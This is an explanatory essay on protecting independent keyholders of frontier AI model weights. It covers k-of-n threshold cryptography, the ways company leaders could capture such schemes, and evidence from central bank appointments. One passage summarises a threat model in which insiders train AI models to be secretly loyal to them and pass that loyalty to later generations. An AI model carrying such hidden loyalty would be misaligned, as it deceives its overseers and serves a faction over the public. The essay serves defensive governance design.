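# Appointment and removal protections for independent keyholders of AI model weights

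## What weight keyholders do and what replacing them would achieve

A weight keyholder is a person or body whose approval counts towards unlocking the weights of an AI model. The keyholder approves by using a key share, a piece of cryptographic data that unlocks the weights only when combined with enough other shares. Under some proposals for governing the most capable ("frontier") AI models, several people independent of the company that built the model would hold key shares, so that the company's leaders could not use or release the model by themselves.

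The scheme depends on keyholders being free to refuse. Lab leaders, meaning the AI company's executives, controlling owners and allied directors, are the ones with a motive to get around a refusal. If they can dismiss a keyholder who refuses and appoint one who agrees, the lock only delays them and perhaps brings them some bad publicity.

### Model weights and the fear of sole control

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and RAND, the American research institute, says they encode the model's core capabilities. A frontier model's weights take up several terabytes, according to the February 2026 *Risk Report* from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Whoever has the weights can run the model on any suitable computers or alter it by further training. Many of a commercial model's safeguards, such as request filters and account monitoring, run on the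 company's own systems and are not part of the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the weights are closely guarded because a thief could run the model elsewhere and escape both monitoring and safeguards.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, concerns the threat from people who already have access, rather than the more common worry of theft by outsiders. It argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse orders. AI systems able to replace those people would remove this old limit on power if the systems obeyed one person.

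As an AI company's models grew more dangerous, the company would let fewer people use them. A chief executive could still demand unrestricted and unmonitored access, citing productivity or legal liability, and employees would find this hard to prevent. Automating AI research would then replace many of those employees. The few people left in charge could train the next model to be secretly loyal to them and have each generation pass that loyalty to the next, until secretly loyal systems were at work in government and the military. They could also hide how capable their models were, since in April 2025 nothing required companies to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally.

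Forethought concludes that security must hold against even the most senior insiders, and suggests multi-party permissions for access to models without guardrails. Its main text does not propose key shares for outsiders.

The argument is a forecast based on invented scenarios and the history of coups, and it assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence. That assumption looks less remote than it did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". A harder objection is that a leader determined to seize power would simply remove the safeguards. Forethought grants that this could happen to many of them, but replies that some safeguards cannot be removed by one person acting alone, and that many potential usurpers are opportunists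 who would act only if they had an easy chance. Both replies fail if the leaders can dismiss the keyholders at will, because the leaders could then remove this safeguard without anyone else's help and would always have an easy chance to act.

### How a k-of-n threshold works

The company would encrypt the weights with an ordinary key a few dozen bytes long, then divide that key among n holders using a threshold scheme. In this scheme, written k of n, any k holders together can unlock the weights, but no fewer.

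The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on a fact about curves. Two points fix a straight line, three fix a parabola, and k points fix a polynomial of degree k − 1. For a 4-of-7 scheme the dealer takes the key s, picks three random numbers a, b and c, and forms the cubic

f(x) = s + ax + bx² + cx³.

The first keyholder receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(7). Any four of them can pool their values, solve for the cubic and read off s, which is f(0). Three cannot, because for every possible value of s some cubic passes through their three points. Their shares therefore tell them nothing about the key. (The calculation uses whole numbers modulo a large prime, which makes that last statement exact.)

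With simple pooling, whoever collects the four values once has the whole key and never needs to ask again. In threshold decryption, each keyholder's device instead computes a partial result for one request, and four partial results complete that request without anyone assembling the divided key. Even then, keyholders control only whether the weights are decrypted. Once the weights are unencrypted on a machine that the lab's leaders control, someone can copy them, and refusing later requests won't undo that. The rules must therefore name the events that need approval, such as loading the weights onto a new cluster, retraining them or sending a copy outside the company, and the hardware must prevent anything else.

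Lab leaders need approval from k of the n keyholders to unlock the weights. Keyholders can block them if n − k + 1 refuse, because fewer than k are then left to approve. In a 4-of-7 scheme, both thresholds are four. The two thresholds always add up to n + 1, so for a fixed number of keyholders, raising one lowers the other.

| Threshold | Approvals needed to unlock | Refusals needed to block |
|---|---|---|
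| 3 of 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 of 7 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 1 |

A high threshold makes the leaders' task harder, but it also raises the risk that the model becomes unusable. In a 6-of-7 scheme, two keyholders can stop a model from running when everyone else wants to run it, and the loss of two shares locks it permanently.

A compliant keyholder will approve whatever the lab leaders ask. The leaders need *k* approvals, but they rarely have to install *k* compliant keyholders, because some of the existing ones may approve a given request on its merits. If *a* of them would, the leaders have to replace only *k* − *a* of the refusers. In a 4-of-7 scheme, they would have to replace four keyholders if all seven refused, but only one if three approved. Close splits are probably the cases to plan for, since leaders will tend to frame a request so that some reasonable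 people would grant it.

Dismissing keyholders without replacing them achieves less. If the leaders dismiss one of the four refusers, six keyholders remain, but the three who approve are still one short of the required four. If the rules instead require a majority of the keyholders in office, the leaders can dismiss two of the refusers, leave the seats empty and win by three to two. A charter should therefore state k as a fixed number. A dismissed keyholder's share also keeps working until someone carries out a resharing, which issues new shares to the changed group so that the old ones stop working.

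### Who controls the weights today

Independent weight keyholders are still a proposal, and no frontier developer has publicly reported giving outsiders key shares to its weights. The published evidence is most complete for Anthropic and much thinner for its competitors, so anyone drafting rules for another company should ask that company directly whether outsiders hold key shares.

Anthropic requires a second person to approve an employee's access to the weights at the time of the request. The employee must also authenticate with a physical security key and give a justification, as Anthropic set out when it introduced the control among its Level 3 protections. The permission expires automatically. The February *Risk Report* specifies that the second person is another employee.

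This is a 2-of-n scheme, where n is the number of employees entitled to take part. It would do little to restrain a determined leader. If twenty employees qualify, blocking access takes 20 − 2 + 1 = 19 refusals, so a requester whom one colleague turns down can ask another. All twenty work for the lab leaders, who can reassign or dismiss them, and the company runs the system that enforces the rule.

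Anthropic designed the control to make a single stolen account or careless employee less likely to expose the weights. The company's Level 3 standard explicitly excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom the February *Risk Report* defines as those who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. A chief executive able to make such a request would fall within that definition. Anthropic widened the exclusion in May 2025. Until then, its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), the company's public commitment on managing severe risks, had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders"; the revised footnote excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised ones.

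Anthropic's advice to the industry goes further than its own practice. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February 2026 version of the policy recommends that the industry protect weights against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic's risk report from the same month still placed sophisticated insiders out of scope.

Company policies are also easy to change. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It finds provisions for updating the policy in all twelve. If a promise about custody appears only in such a policy, the company can drop it whenever it wants.

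Outsiders have other roles at Anthropic, which a drafter should distinguish from custody of the weights. According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to protect the company's mission, has been able since April 2026 to request outside review of the risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. The trust can also appoint a majority of the directors, while the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters after the company's stock market flotation in November, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. This gives the trust real influence over who runs the company, but it acts through a board, and the weights stay usable while the board decides.

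Outside evaluators are even further from being keyholders. The British defence and security think tank RUSI (2026) defines third-party evaluation as an assessment of a model by an organisation distinct from its developer. Amodei reports that Anthropic now goes beyond occasional assessments and works with embedded evaluators who have access like that of employees. Evaluators can discover and report misuse, but they would need a different power to stop it.

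*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a standard from the vendor OPAQUE that ties weights to approved machines. The standard could supply the hardware component of a keyholder scheme, but it involves no human keyholders, and its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

### Ways of turning a refusal into an approval

If a keyholder refuses a request, lab leaders have five ways to get a keyholder who will comply, and a rule that blocks one of these ways can leave the other four open.

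Those with the power to remove a keyholder can respond to a refusal by dismissing the keyholder. Under at-will removal, they can do so at any time and for any reason or none, as American employers ordinarily can. For-cause removal limits them to stated grounds, such as neglect of duty or misconduct, and a carefully drafted list will make clear that refusing a request is not one of them. A notice-and-reasons rule allows dismissal for any reason, but only after advance notice and a written explanation to an outside body. This rule delays the dismissal without preventing it, and produces a document that others can challenge.

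The leaders can replace a keyholder without proving misconduct by choosing someone else when the term ends. The prospect alone may be enough to secure the keyholder's approval, because a keyholder who hopes for a second term has a reason to approve requests in the first. Staggered terms, which end on different dates so that few seats fall vacant at once, slow this kind of replacement but don't prevent it.

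They can suspend a keyholder, who then keeps the title but may not act, perhaps while an investigation runs. If the rules let a substitute act in the keyholder's place meanwhile, suspension achieves what dismissal would without meeting the conditions for dismissal.

When a keyholder falls ill or resigns, the leaders can install an acting replacement, a temporary office-holder who has not gone through the normal appointment procedure, and then delay the permanent appointment. A holdover rule lets an office-holder stay on after the term ends until a successor takes over, but it doesn't help when a keyholder has died or resigned.

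They can also press an uncooperative keyholder to resign, by cutting their pay and support, threatening a lawsuit or turning staff and investors against them. This route is the hardest to legislate against because, on paper, the keyholder left by choice. OpenAI's directors faced similar pressure after they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Stokel-Walker recounts that Altman returned four days later after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors responsible for the dismissal left the board. Although the exact dynamics remain in dispute, the directors' formal power to remove the chief executive did not keep most of them in their seats.

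### Three public offices as models

No independent weight keyholder has yet held office, so the evidence on what protects one has to come from comparable roles. Governments have long had officials whose job includes refusing their requests, and three kinds of these offices serve as models.

Central bank governors set interest rates, and governments approaching an election often want lower ones. To protect governors from this pressure, the law usually gives them long terms and limits the grounds for removing them. The seven members of the US Federal Reserve's Board of Governors have staggered fourteen-year terms, and the statute lets the president remove one only "for cause". European Union law allows a national central bank governor to be dismissed only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. A keyholder with similar protections could expect to still be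 in the role after the lab leaders who made the appointment had left.

Independent commissioners sit on boards, often as regulators of an industry, and decide by vote. Congress set up the Federal Trade Commission in 1914 with five members serving staggered seven-year terms. No more than three could belong to one party, and a president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. The number of seats is part of the protection, because a president who wants a different decision may have to change several of them. Of the three offices, this is the closest to a k-of-n scheme. A 2026 Supreme Court ruling determines whether Congress can still bind a president in this way, but a company can still copy the design in its charter, and another country's legislature can copy it in law.

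Inspectors general audit and investigate US government agencies from within. Those the president appoints have no fixed term, and the president may dismiss them for any reason after giving Congress thirty days' notice and a written explanation. This is the weakest formal protection of the three, so it is probably the easiest to get a company to accept. President Trump's dismissals of inspectors general in 2020 showed that the written explanation can contain very little.

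## Deciding who appoints the keyholders

Even keyholders who can't be dismissed will eventually leave and be replaced. If the lab's leaders choose the replacements, they can get round a refusal without removing anyone. Suppose that all seven keyholders in a 4-of-7 scheme refuse a request, and that one seat falls vacant each year. Leaders who fill every vacancy with a compliant keyholder will have the four approvals they need after four years. If the keyholders had refused by four to three, the leaders would only have to wait for one of the four to leave. Longer terms would only delay this.

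Removal protection then works in the leaders' favour. A for-cause rule protects a compliant keyholder as much as it protected the one who refused, so a later board that regrets the appointment cannot easily undo it.

Central banks provide the best evidence on whether people with the power to appoint behave like this. Many countries strengthened their governors' legal position from the late 1980s onwards, while politicians continued to choose the governors.

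### Appointments after legal reform

Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, examined 317 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries between January 1985 and January 2020. They counted an appointment as politically motivated if it favoured someone likely to be more loyal to the government than to the bank's mandate. Nobody can observe loyalty directly, so they used three tests. They searched each governor's biography for a government job immediately before the appointment, a link to the ruling party, or a relative in it. They read the international English-language press from around the date of the appointment for reports of a political motive. They also emailed 587 academic economists outside the central banks to ask whether governors in their country had been politically independent when appointed, and 262 replied. Each appointment's score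 is the share of the three tests on which it counted as independent, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.55, and fewer than a third of the governors scored 1.

Laws on central bank independence grew much stronger after 1997, but governors' independence scores barely moved. Ioannidou and colleagues compared each country with itself over time, controlling for government stability and the governor's earlier career, among other things. They found no relationship between the strength of the law and the independence of the governors politicians chose under it. The result was the same when they looked only at the provisions on appointing, keeping and dismissing governors, which reformers had written to keep politics out. Governors were much less independent than the law would suggest in some countries, most of all Bolivia and Venezuela, while Britain and Australia were at the other extreme, with governors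 more independent than the law would suggest.

The result was worse in countries whose central banks had also gained control of monetary policy, where stronger legal protection for governors went with more political appointments. In the estimate with the most controls, a protection score 0.1 higher went with an independence score about 0.14 lower in countries that were not joining the European Union. A weight keyholder would have both job security and real power, which together make a position worth capturing.

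Economists call this kind of displacement the seesaw effect. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) explain in *When does policy reform work?* that politicians use some policy instrument to satisfy a powerful group. When a reform takes away that instrument but leaves the group and its demands in place, the politicians turn to another. Colombia and Argentina both made their central banks independent in 1991. Inflation fell in both countries, and government spending rose as a share of the economy, as one would expect if politicians had replaced cheap central bank loans with public money. Acemoglu and colleagues found that, more widely, spending rose in the countries where central bank independence went with lower inflation.

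Ioannidou and colleagues argue that a government that can no longer give the governor orders has more reason to care who the governor is. Lab leaders would have the same incentive. If they couldn't dismiss a keyholder, they would still want a compliant one, so each appointment would matter more to them.

These findings do not prove that legal protection causes political appointments, because governments choose when to reform, and the pressures behind a reform, such as an economic crisis, may also affect whom they appoint. Ioannidou and colleagues tried to address this by using reforms elsewhere in a region to predict each country's own, since reforms tend to spread among neighbours. They again found no link between stronger laws and more independent governors, but they accept that a regional shock could drive both laws and appointments. They did not report this check for the finding that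 protected and powerful governors were more often political choices, so that finding is less secure. Central banks also tended to gain control of policy together with other freedoms, such as control of their own finances, and the data cannot separate the effects. In addition, the economists surveyed in 2020 were judging some appointments from the 1980s. A drafter needs only the more secure finding that three decades of stronger laws did not produce more independent appointees.

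A government that wants control of its central bank may not need to dismiss anyone. In *Populism and central bank independence*, Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan studied about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018 and found that a rise in populism within a country went with weaker central bank laws but not with more early replacements of governors. They suggest that governments may prefer quieter methods, including pressure on appointments, because dismissals are conspicuous and can alarm investors. Consistent with this, Ioannidou and colleagues also found that more populist governments were more likely to appoint politically connected governors. A company's leaders could similarly take over a keyholder scheme over several years by controlling who fills each vacancy, without dismissing a keyholder.

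### What the allies did in office

The economists whom Ioannidou and colleagues surveyed thought that political appointees generally remained influenced by whoever had chosen them. They judged, in hindsight, that central bank governors who had scored as political at appointment were less independent in office. Inflation was also higher under these governors, but Ioannidou and colleagues point out that the causation could run the other way, because a government in trouble with inflation or debt may be more willing to appoint an ally.

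Vuletin and Zhu (2011), in *Replacing a “Disobedient” Central Bank Governor with a “Docile” One*, distinguished whether a governor left early from whether the successor was an ally of the government, which earlier counts of governor changes had not done. They found that early exits and replacements by allies raised inflation, and that other changes of governor did not. Qureshi (2017), who reused their data in *Monetary Policy Shifts and Central Bank Independence*, reports that it covered 42 countries from 1972 to 2006. An exit was early if it came before the end of the governor's first official term. A successor counted as an ally only if he or she had worked in an economic ministry or a top economic agency within the previous year. The distinction matters for a charter because a ban on dismissal addresses early exits but does not prevent the appointment of allies.

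In *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) study 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. They treat each departure and the appointment that followed as one transition. They coded a transition as routine if it followed clear rules and the news reports showed neither government displeasure with the outgoing governor nor political favour towards the new one. All three then independently read the news on the remaining transitions. They coded departures over personal scandals as non-political, such as that of the Swiss governor who resigned in 2012 after his spouse bought dollars, and the rest as politically motivated.

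Fifty of the 132 transitions, or 38%, were political by this test. The share was 48% in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies. Eleven economies had no political transitions, while in four at least three-quarters were political. Legal independence again had almost no predictive value.

One of the fifty was in India in 2016. Governors of the Reserve Bank of India served three-year terms, and for two decades each had then received a two-year extension. Critics publicly attacked the governor, Raghuram Rajan, in the weeks before the extension would have come, and he left without one. Rules on dismissal would not have protected him, because his term had ended. In Argentina, central bank governors changed with the government's wishes. Qureshi recalls that one resigned in 2014 after less than a year and was replaced by Alejandro Vanoli, whom analysts considered closer to the president's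 economic policies. A new president, Mauricio Macri, took office the following year, called Vanoli unqualified and nominated someone else.

After the announcement of a political transition, short-term interest rates fell, actual and expected inflation rose, and economic growth picked up temporarily. Interest rates did not change notably after routine transitions. Governments that pressure a central bank usually want cheaper credit, so the fall in rates is the closest this research comes to evidence that appointees deliver what their appointers wanted. Forecasters also trusted political appointees less. When inflation was one percentage point above forecast, they raised their inflation expectations for the year ahead by 0.79 points under a political appointee and by 0.36 points under other governors.

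The effects were strongest when the new governor was "unorthodox", meaning someone who favoured unconventional tools and was willing to coordinate with the finance ministry. Expected inflation five years ahead rose by about one percentage point in the two years after such appointments, and hardly moved after political appointments of orthodox governors. Bolhuis and colleagues based the label on news from a governor's whole term, so some governors may have been labelled unorthodox because of the results that the label is supposed to explain. Orthodox governors took over in 32 of the 50 political transitions, and interest rates fell in the second year under them too, so a keyholder with excellent credentials may likewise be compliant.

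A precise mandate and multiple seats could each make a keyholder's loyalties matter less than a central bank governor's. Ioannidou and colleagues found that a governor's independence made little difference to inflation where the bank had an explicit inflation target, which suggests that a charter should spell out when keyholders must refuse. Having several seats could help because one compliant keyholder among seven has much less power than a governor, provided that the leaders don't also choose the other six.

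### How leaders can capture each appointment procedure

The mildest restriction lets lab leaders nominate keyholders and requires an outside body to confirm them. Its weakness is that the leaders will nominate the most compliant qualified candidate the body would accept. The body can reject an obvious crony, but it can't choose the candidate it would prefer, and after seven appointments all seven seats will belong to people it was barely willing to confirm. It also has to judge nominees from the outside, and their files won't show a private understanding with the chief executive.

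A company's leaders can also gain influence over the body that confirms keyholders, for instance by making it depend on them for grants or contracts. Confirmation by the company's own board adds little protection if the leaders' allies hold a majority of its seats.

Outside scrutiny seems to work better when the outsider has something the appointer needs. Ioannidou and colleagues found that legal protection was less likely to coincide with political appointments in countries that were joining the European Union. Governors who took office while their country was under an IMF programme scored about 0.47 higher on the independence index than others in the same country. In both cases the government had a great deal to lose by annoying an outsider, although neither involved a confirmation procedure. A body that confirms keyholders can have some of the same leverage if the charter fixes the threshold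 k. An empty seat then brings the leaders no closer to the threshold, so the body can reject a poor nominee and wait.

Reversing the order, so that the outsiders nominate and the leaders may object, gives the outsiders more control. If the outsiders must offer a list of three names, the leaders will pick the most compliant. Offering a single name and allowing the leaders one or two objections gives them less influence over the choice.

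A charter can also split the seats among several appointing bodies, such as the board, a university, a government agency and a charity, so that leaders who want k allies have to win over more than one appointer. The euro area works roughly this way. Each country chooses the governor of its own central bank, and the governors sit on the Governing Council of the European Central Bank, so one government can pick only a small part of the council. Ioannidou and colleagues estimate that a governor's independence mattered less for inflation inside the euro area than outside it, although the difference was not statistically significant.

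Leaders will look for the weakest appointer in a split scheme. A university department that the company funds may accept whatever name the leaders suggest, and so may a small charity with no staff to search for candidates. Other appointers will share the leaders' aims without being pressured. An investor wants revenue from the model, and a defence ministry may want to use it without restrictions. An appointer outside the leaders' control may still be biased. When the governor of the Czech central bank resigned in 2000, President Havel had the formal power to appoint a successor. He passed over the government's recommendations and chose a candidate whom the *Financial Times* linked to his own political allies.

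Another approach is to limit how many members may belong to one party, whoever appoints them. Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Federal Trade Commission established; membership; vacancies; seal*, the president appoints all five commissioners with the Senate's consent, and at most three may come from one party. Three is still a majority, so the president's party can win every vote. Dissenters can see the papers and object in public, but they can't block anything. The Federal Election Commission also allows at most three members from one party, but it has six seats, so neither party can reach a majority. A similar limit for keyholders would have to be lower than k to stop one faction from unlocking the weights.

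The statute's cap on one party's share of seats does not guarantee that dissenters will serve, because it reserves no seats for the other party and the president chooses the minority members too. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §41*, a summary of the statute, the remaining commissioners can use all of the commission's powers despite a vacancy, so a president can leave the other party's seats empty. A president can also appoint an independent who agrees with the administration. A chart of past commissioners from the Federal Trade Commission (2018) has a label for independents.

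An AI company has no political parties, so its charter would have to limit the number of keyholders with ties to the company and define what counts as a tie. A narrow definition would miss many of them. In Ioannidou and colleagues' data, about 27% of governors came straight from a government job, but about 55% had some tie to the government, so a ban on recent government employees would have let through roughly half of those with ties. For keyholders, the definition should also cover shares, grants, consulting work and family. It still won't exclude someone who would approve every request without any reward because they believe in the chief executive's mission.

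The members of a self-perpetuating board choose their own successors, as at the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's, so leaders have no formal part in filling seats. As long as most members stay independent, leaders gain nothing by waiting for seats to open. But somebody has to choose the first members, and if the leaders do, those members can keep appointing people like themselves indefinitely. A board can also go wrong on its own, by recruiting friends or refusing every request, and nobody outside has the power to correct it.

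If keyholders elect their own successors, the rule for electing them needs as much care as the number of keyholders required to unlock the weights. Suppose that a 6-of-7 scheme fills vacancies by majority vote and that four of the seven keyholders are compliant. The four cannot unlock the weights, but when one of the three refusers leaves, they can outvote the other two and elect a fifth ally. When another refuser leaves, they can elect a sixth, which gives them enough votes to unlock the weights. To prevent this, the charter would have to require at least as many votes to elect a successor as to unlock the weights. In a 6-of-7 scheme, that means all six remaining members would have to agree, so any one of them could keep the seat empty. A 4-of-7 scheme avoids this problem because four votes are a majority of the six remaining members.

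### Capping the seats that leaders fill

A drafter can combine these procedures, and a simple count shows whether the leaders could ever appoint their way to the threshold. Let L be the number of seats that they fill. At worst, all L of their appointees are compliant, which gives the leaders L approvals, and they need k. So if

L ≤ k − 1,

appointments alone never give them the threshold, however long they wait. Refilling a seat that they already control adds nothing, and at least k − L approvals must come from keyholders whom other bodies chose. In a 4-of-7 scheme, the leaders may therefore fill at most three seats.

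Three is the limit, and a cautious drafter would stay below it, because leaders with three allies have to persuade only one of the other four keyholders. The table gives the number they must persuade in a 4-of-7 scheme. The last column gives their chance of success if each outside keyholder has a 10% chance of approving a bad request, independently of the others. (The 10% is an illustration, not an estimate.)

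| Seats the leaders fill | Approvals needed from the others | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 7 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 3 of 6 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2 of 5 | 8.1% |
| 3 | 1 of 4 | 34.4% |
| 4 | 0 of 3 | 100% |

Giving up the third seat cuts the leaders' chance by about three-quarters. Real keyholders would not decide independently, since they would all hear the same case from the same company. If their mistakes tend to coincide, the chances are higher than the table shows for zero, one or two seats, and lower for three. Two seats seem a reasonable ceiling for a scheme of this size, and would still give the leaders a voice among the keyholders.

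The same arithmetic applies to every other appointing body. None should fill k seats. None should fill enough seats to block a request by itself either, unless the drafter means to give it a veto. In a 5-of-7 scheme, for example, a government agency that fills three seats could keep the model locked without anyone else's agreement.

The cap works only if the drafter counts L correctly, which requires knowing who controls the other appointing bodies. If the leaders choose the members of a body that fills two seats, or can abolish it or cut off its money, those two seats belong in L. So do any seats filled by the company's board if the founders elect the whole board. At Anthropic, by contrast, an outside trust can appoint a majority of the directors. A seat should also count towards L if the leaders nominate the keyholder and an outsider confirms the nomination, because the keyholder is still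 the leaders' choice.

The rule also assumes that the other bodies fill their seats on time. If one misses a deadline and the charter lets the leaders fill the seat by default, L rises by one, so the appointment should pass to another outside body instead. The cap also doesn't protect against an outside body that wants the leaders' request to succeed. For example, a government agency that wants the model for itself may appoint keyholders who sincerely approve the request. Finally, the leaders must be unable to change the numbers the rule depends on. If they fill three of seven seats and can create an eighth for themselves, they have four approvals and the cap fails.

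A cap makes dismissing a keyholder less useful to the leaders, because the university that chose the keyholder also chooses the replacement. The leaders could still keep dismissing the university's choices until it sent someone more accommodating, but by then good candidates might have stopped accepting the job. Ioannidou and colleagues, drawing on the work of Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, describe the same problem at central banks, where governments that look for loyalty deter people committed to the bank's mandate from seeking the job.

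## Setting terms, staggering them and filling vacancies

A cap limits how many seats lab leaders can ever fill, and the rules on terms and vacancies determine how soon they can fill them and whether the scheme still works when a seat is empty. Long terms may give less protection than they appear to. At the US Federal Reserve, where terms are very long, most governors leave well before their terms end.

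### The arithmetic of staggered terms

Suppose that n keyholders serve terms of T years and that the terms end at even intervals. One seat then opens every T/n years. Leaders who want m seats must wait for m terms to end. If the first term ends the day after a refusal, they have m − 1 further intervals to wait. If a term ended the day before the refusal, they have to wait almost m intervals. The wait is therefore between

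(m − 1)T/n and mT/n years.

The Federal Reserve Board has seven governors with staggered fourteen-year terms, so a seat opens every two years. According to the Federal Reserve, the terms end on 31 January of even-numbered years. Presidents take office in January of odd-numbered years, so the fourth seat, which would give a president a majority, opens just over seven years after their first inauguration. In American Banker's *About The Fed*, Bill Hampel of the credit union association CUNA says this is intended, so that a president can name a majority only late in a second term.

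The table applies the formula to seven keyholders. Five years is close to the usual term of a central bank governor, eight years is the term on the European Central Bank's executive board, and fourteen years is the term on the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors.

| Term | One seat | Two seats | Four seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0–0.7 years | 0.7–1.4 years | 2.1–2.9 years |
| 8 years | 0–1.1 years | 1.1–2.3 years | 3.4–4.6 years |
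| 14 years | 0–2 years | 2–4 years | 6–8 years |

Staggering mainly protects keyholders who refuse a request by a wide margin. It guarantees no delay when the leaders need only one more seat. If the keyholders in a 4-of-7 scheme refuse a request by four to three, the next term to end may be a refuser's, possibly within a week. If the three approvers' terms happen to end first, the leaders have to wait up to four intervals, but a drafter can't arrange that in advance.

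### How long governors actually stay

The formula also assumes that everyone serves a full term. Governors who have left the Federal Reserve Board since its reorganisation in 1936 served 6.8 years on average, with a median of 5.2, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2026 report *Federal Reserve Board*. Brookings' *Who has to leave the Federal Reserve next?*, a commentary last updated in 2025, reports that only two governors in half a century had served more than fourteen years. Some tenures were short because a governor who fills a seat mid-term serves only the rest of the predecessor's term, and many other governors resigned.

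Replacing T with 6.8 years gives a vacancy roughly every year instead of every two. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, found the same rate when it counted departures in about 2015. At that rate, a president would gain four seats in three to four years, within a single term. Service dates from the Congressional Research Service show that this has become normal. The table gives the time from each president's inauguration until four of their appointees sat on the board together.

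| President | Fourth appointee took office | Months after inauguration |
|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | August 2002 | 19 |
| Barack Obama | May 2012 | 40 |
| Donald Trump (first term) | December 2020 | 47 |
| Joe Biden | September 2023 | 32 |

If seats had opened only when staggered terms expired, Bush and Obama would each have made four appointments in eight years. Bush made eight and Obama six, and each also reappointed two people. Biden made four appointments and one reappointment in four years, although only two seats were due to open.

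Congress tried to encourage Federal Reserve governors to serve their full terms. The Federal Reserve Act bars departing governors from working for a member bank for two years, but exempts those who have served a full term. This exemption has evidently not been enough to keep governors from leaving early.

Governors can also time their departures to influence who chooses their successors. Irwin (2026), in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, notes that governors have tended to leave once their time as chair or vice chair ends. Jerome Powell stepped down as chair in May 2026 but stayed on as a governor. Irwin suggests that Powell and others may feel freer to leave now that a Democratic Senate is likely to block replacements who would not respect the Fed's independence. A keyholder who wants to leave might likewise stay on unwillingly if the leaders would fill the seat.

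Some early departures are less voluntary. *When is a central bank governor replaced?* (Dreher, Sturm and de Haan, 2010) uses data from many countries for 1970 to 2005 to estimate how likely a governor was to be replaced before the legal term ended. It tests each possible cause alongside many combinations of the others to find those that consistently predicted replacement. Replacement was more likely as more of the term elapsed, when the government or the political system was unstable, when there was an election, and where private credit was large relative to the economy.

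The role of inflation is less clear. *When is a central bank governor fired?* (Dreher, de Haan and Sturm, 2006), an earlier version covering 137 countries, listed high inflation among the causes but not private credit. A related paper, *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?* (Dreher, de Haan and Sturm, 2007), warned that high turnover of governors is an unreliable sign that a central bank lacks independence, because some governors may have lost their jobs over inflation. For the same reason, a drafter shouldn't assume that every early departure results from political interference.

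The findings on elections and instability are the most useful for a keyholder scheme. The nearest equivalents at a company are a new chief executive, a takeover or a fight for control of the board. These events can happen in the middle of a term, so a charter should state that none of them ends a keyholder's term or reopens an appointment. It should also prevent the company from shortening current terms, including through retroactive term limits.

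A shorter term that people complete may protect a scheme as well as a longer one that they leave early. The dates in the European Central Bank's *Executive Board members’ terms of office* show that, of the fourteen people who joined the board after the bank's launch in 1998 and have since left, nine served their full eight-year terms. The fourteen averaged 6.8 years, the same as Federal Reserve governors, who have fourteen-year terms. The comparison is rough, since the jobs differ and many governors started partway through a term. Still, seven or eight years seems a more realistic term for a keyholder than fourteen.

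### Renewable terms and single terms

Most central banks let governors serve more than one term. Central Banking's *Governors serve unlimited terms in half of central banks* reports a 2025 survey of 64 central banks, in which half had no limit on the number of terms, 42% allowed two and three banks allowed only one. Central Banking's *European governors serve longest average term length* reports the publication's 2026 survey, in which terms averaged 5.5 years across 62 central banks and ranged from two to eight years.

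A renewable term gives whoever decides on renewal a hold over the incumbent. Let V be what a second term is worth to a keyholder, p the chance of getting it after refusing a request, and q the chance after approving. Approving is then worth

(q − p)V

to the keyholder, apart from the merits of the request. If a second term would pay $1 million in total and approval raises the chance of renewal from 20% to 80%, the keyholder stands to gain $600,000 by approving. (The figures are an illustration.) The leaders never have to make a threat, because the keyholder can work this out alone. Those who refuse anyway can lose the post without a dismissal, as Raghuram Rajan did at the Reserve Bank of India.

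A ban on second terms removes the incentive to please the leaders, because keyholders have no chance of renewal whatever they decide. Letting an outside body decide on renewal weakens the leaders' influence, but gives keyholders a reason to please that body. Renewal keeps experienced people and offers an easy way to part with someone lazy or incompetent, but for keyholders these advantages seem worth giving up. Staggered terms already ensure that most of the group is experienced at any time, and a rule allowing removal for cause can cover neglect.

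The Federal Reserve bars governors from reappointment after a full fourteen-year term, but not after filling the remainder of someone else's term. Lisa Cook, for example, joined in 2022 to complete an unexpired term and received a full term the following year. The chair's four-year term is also renewable, so a president can offer reappointment as chair even to a governor whose seat is secure. Keyholders should therefore have no chair with extra pay or powers, unless they choose the chair themselves.

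The European Central Bank has a stricter rule, which limits executive board members to a single eight-year term, according to the treaty text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database. National leaders appoint the members by qualified majority, so no government can fill a seat alone. A member who can't be reappointed may still want a good job afterwards, so keyholders also need a ban on working for the company or its main investors for some years after they leave. Unlike the Federal Reserve's ban, it should apply even to those who complete their terms.

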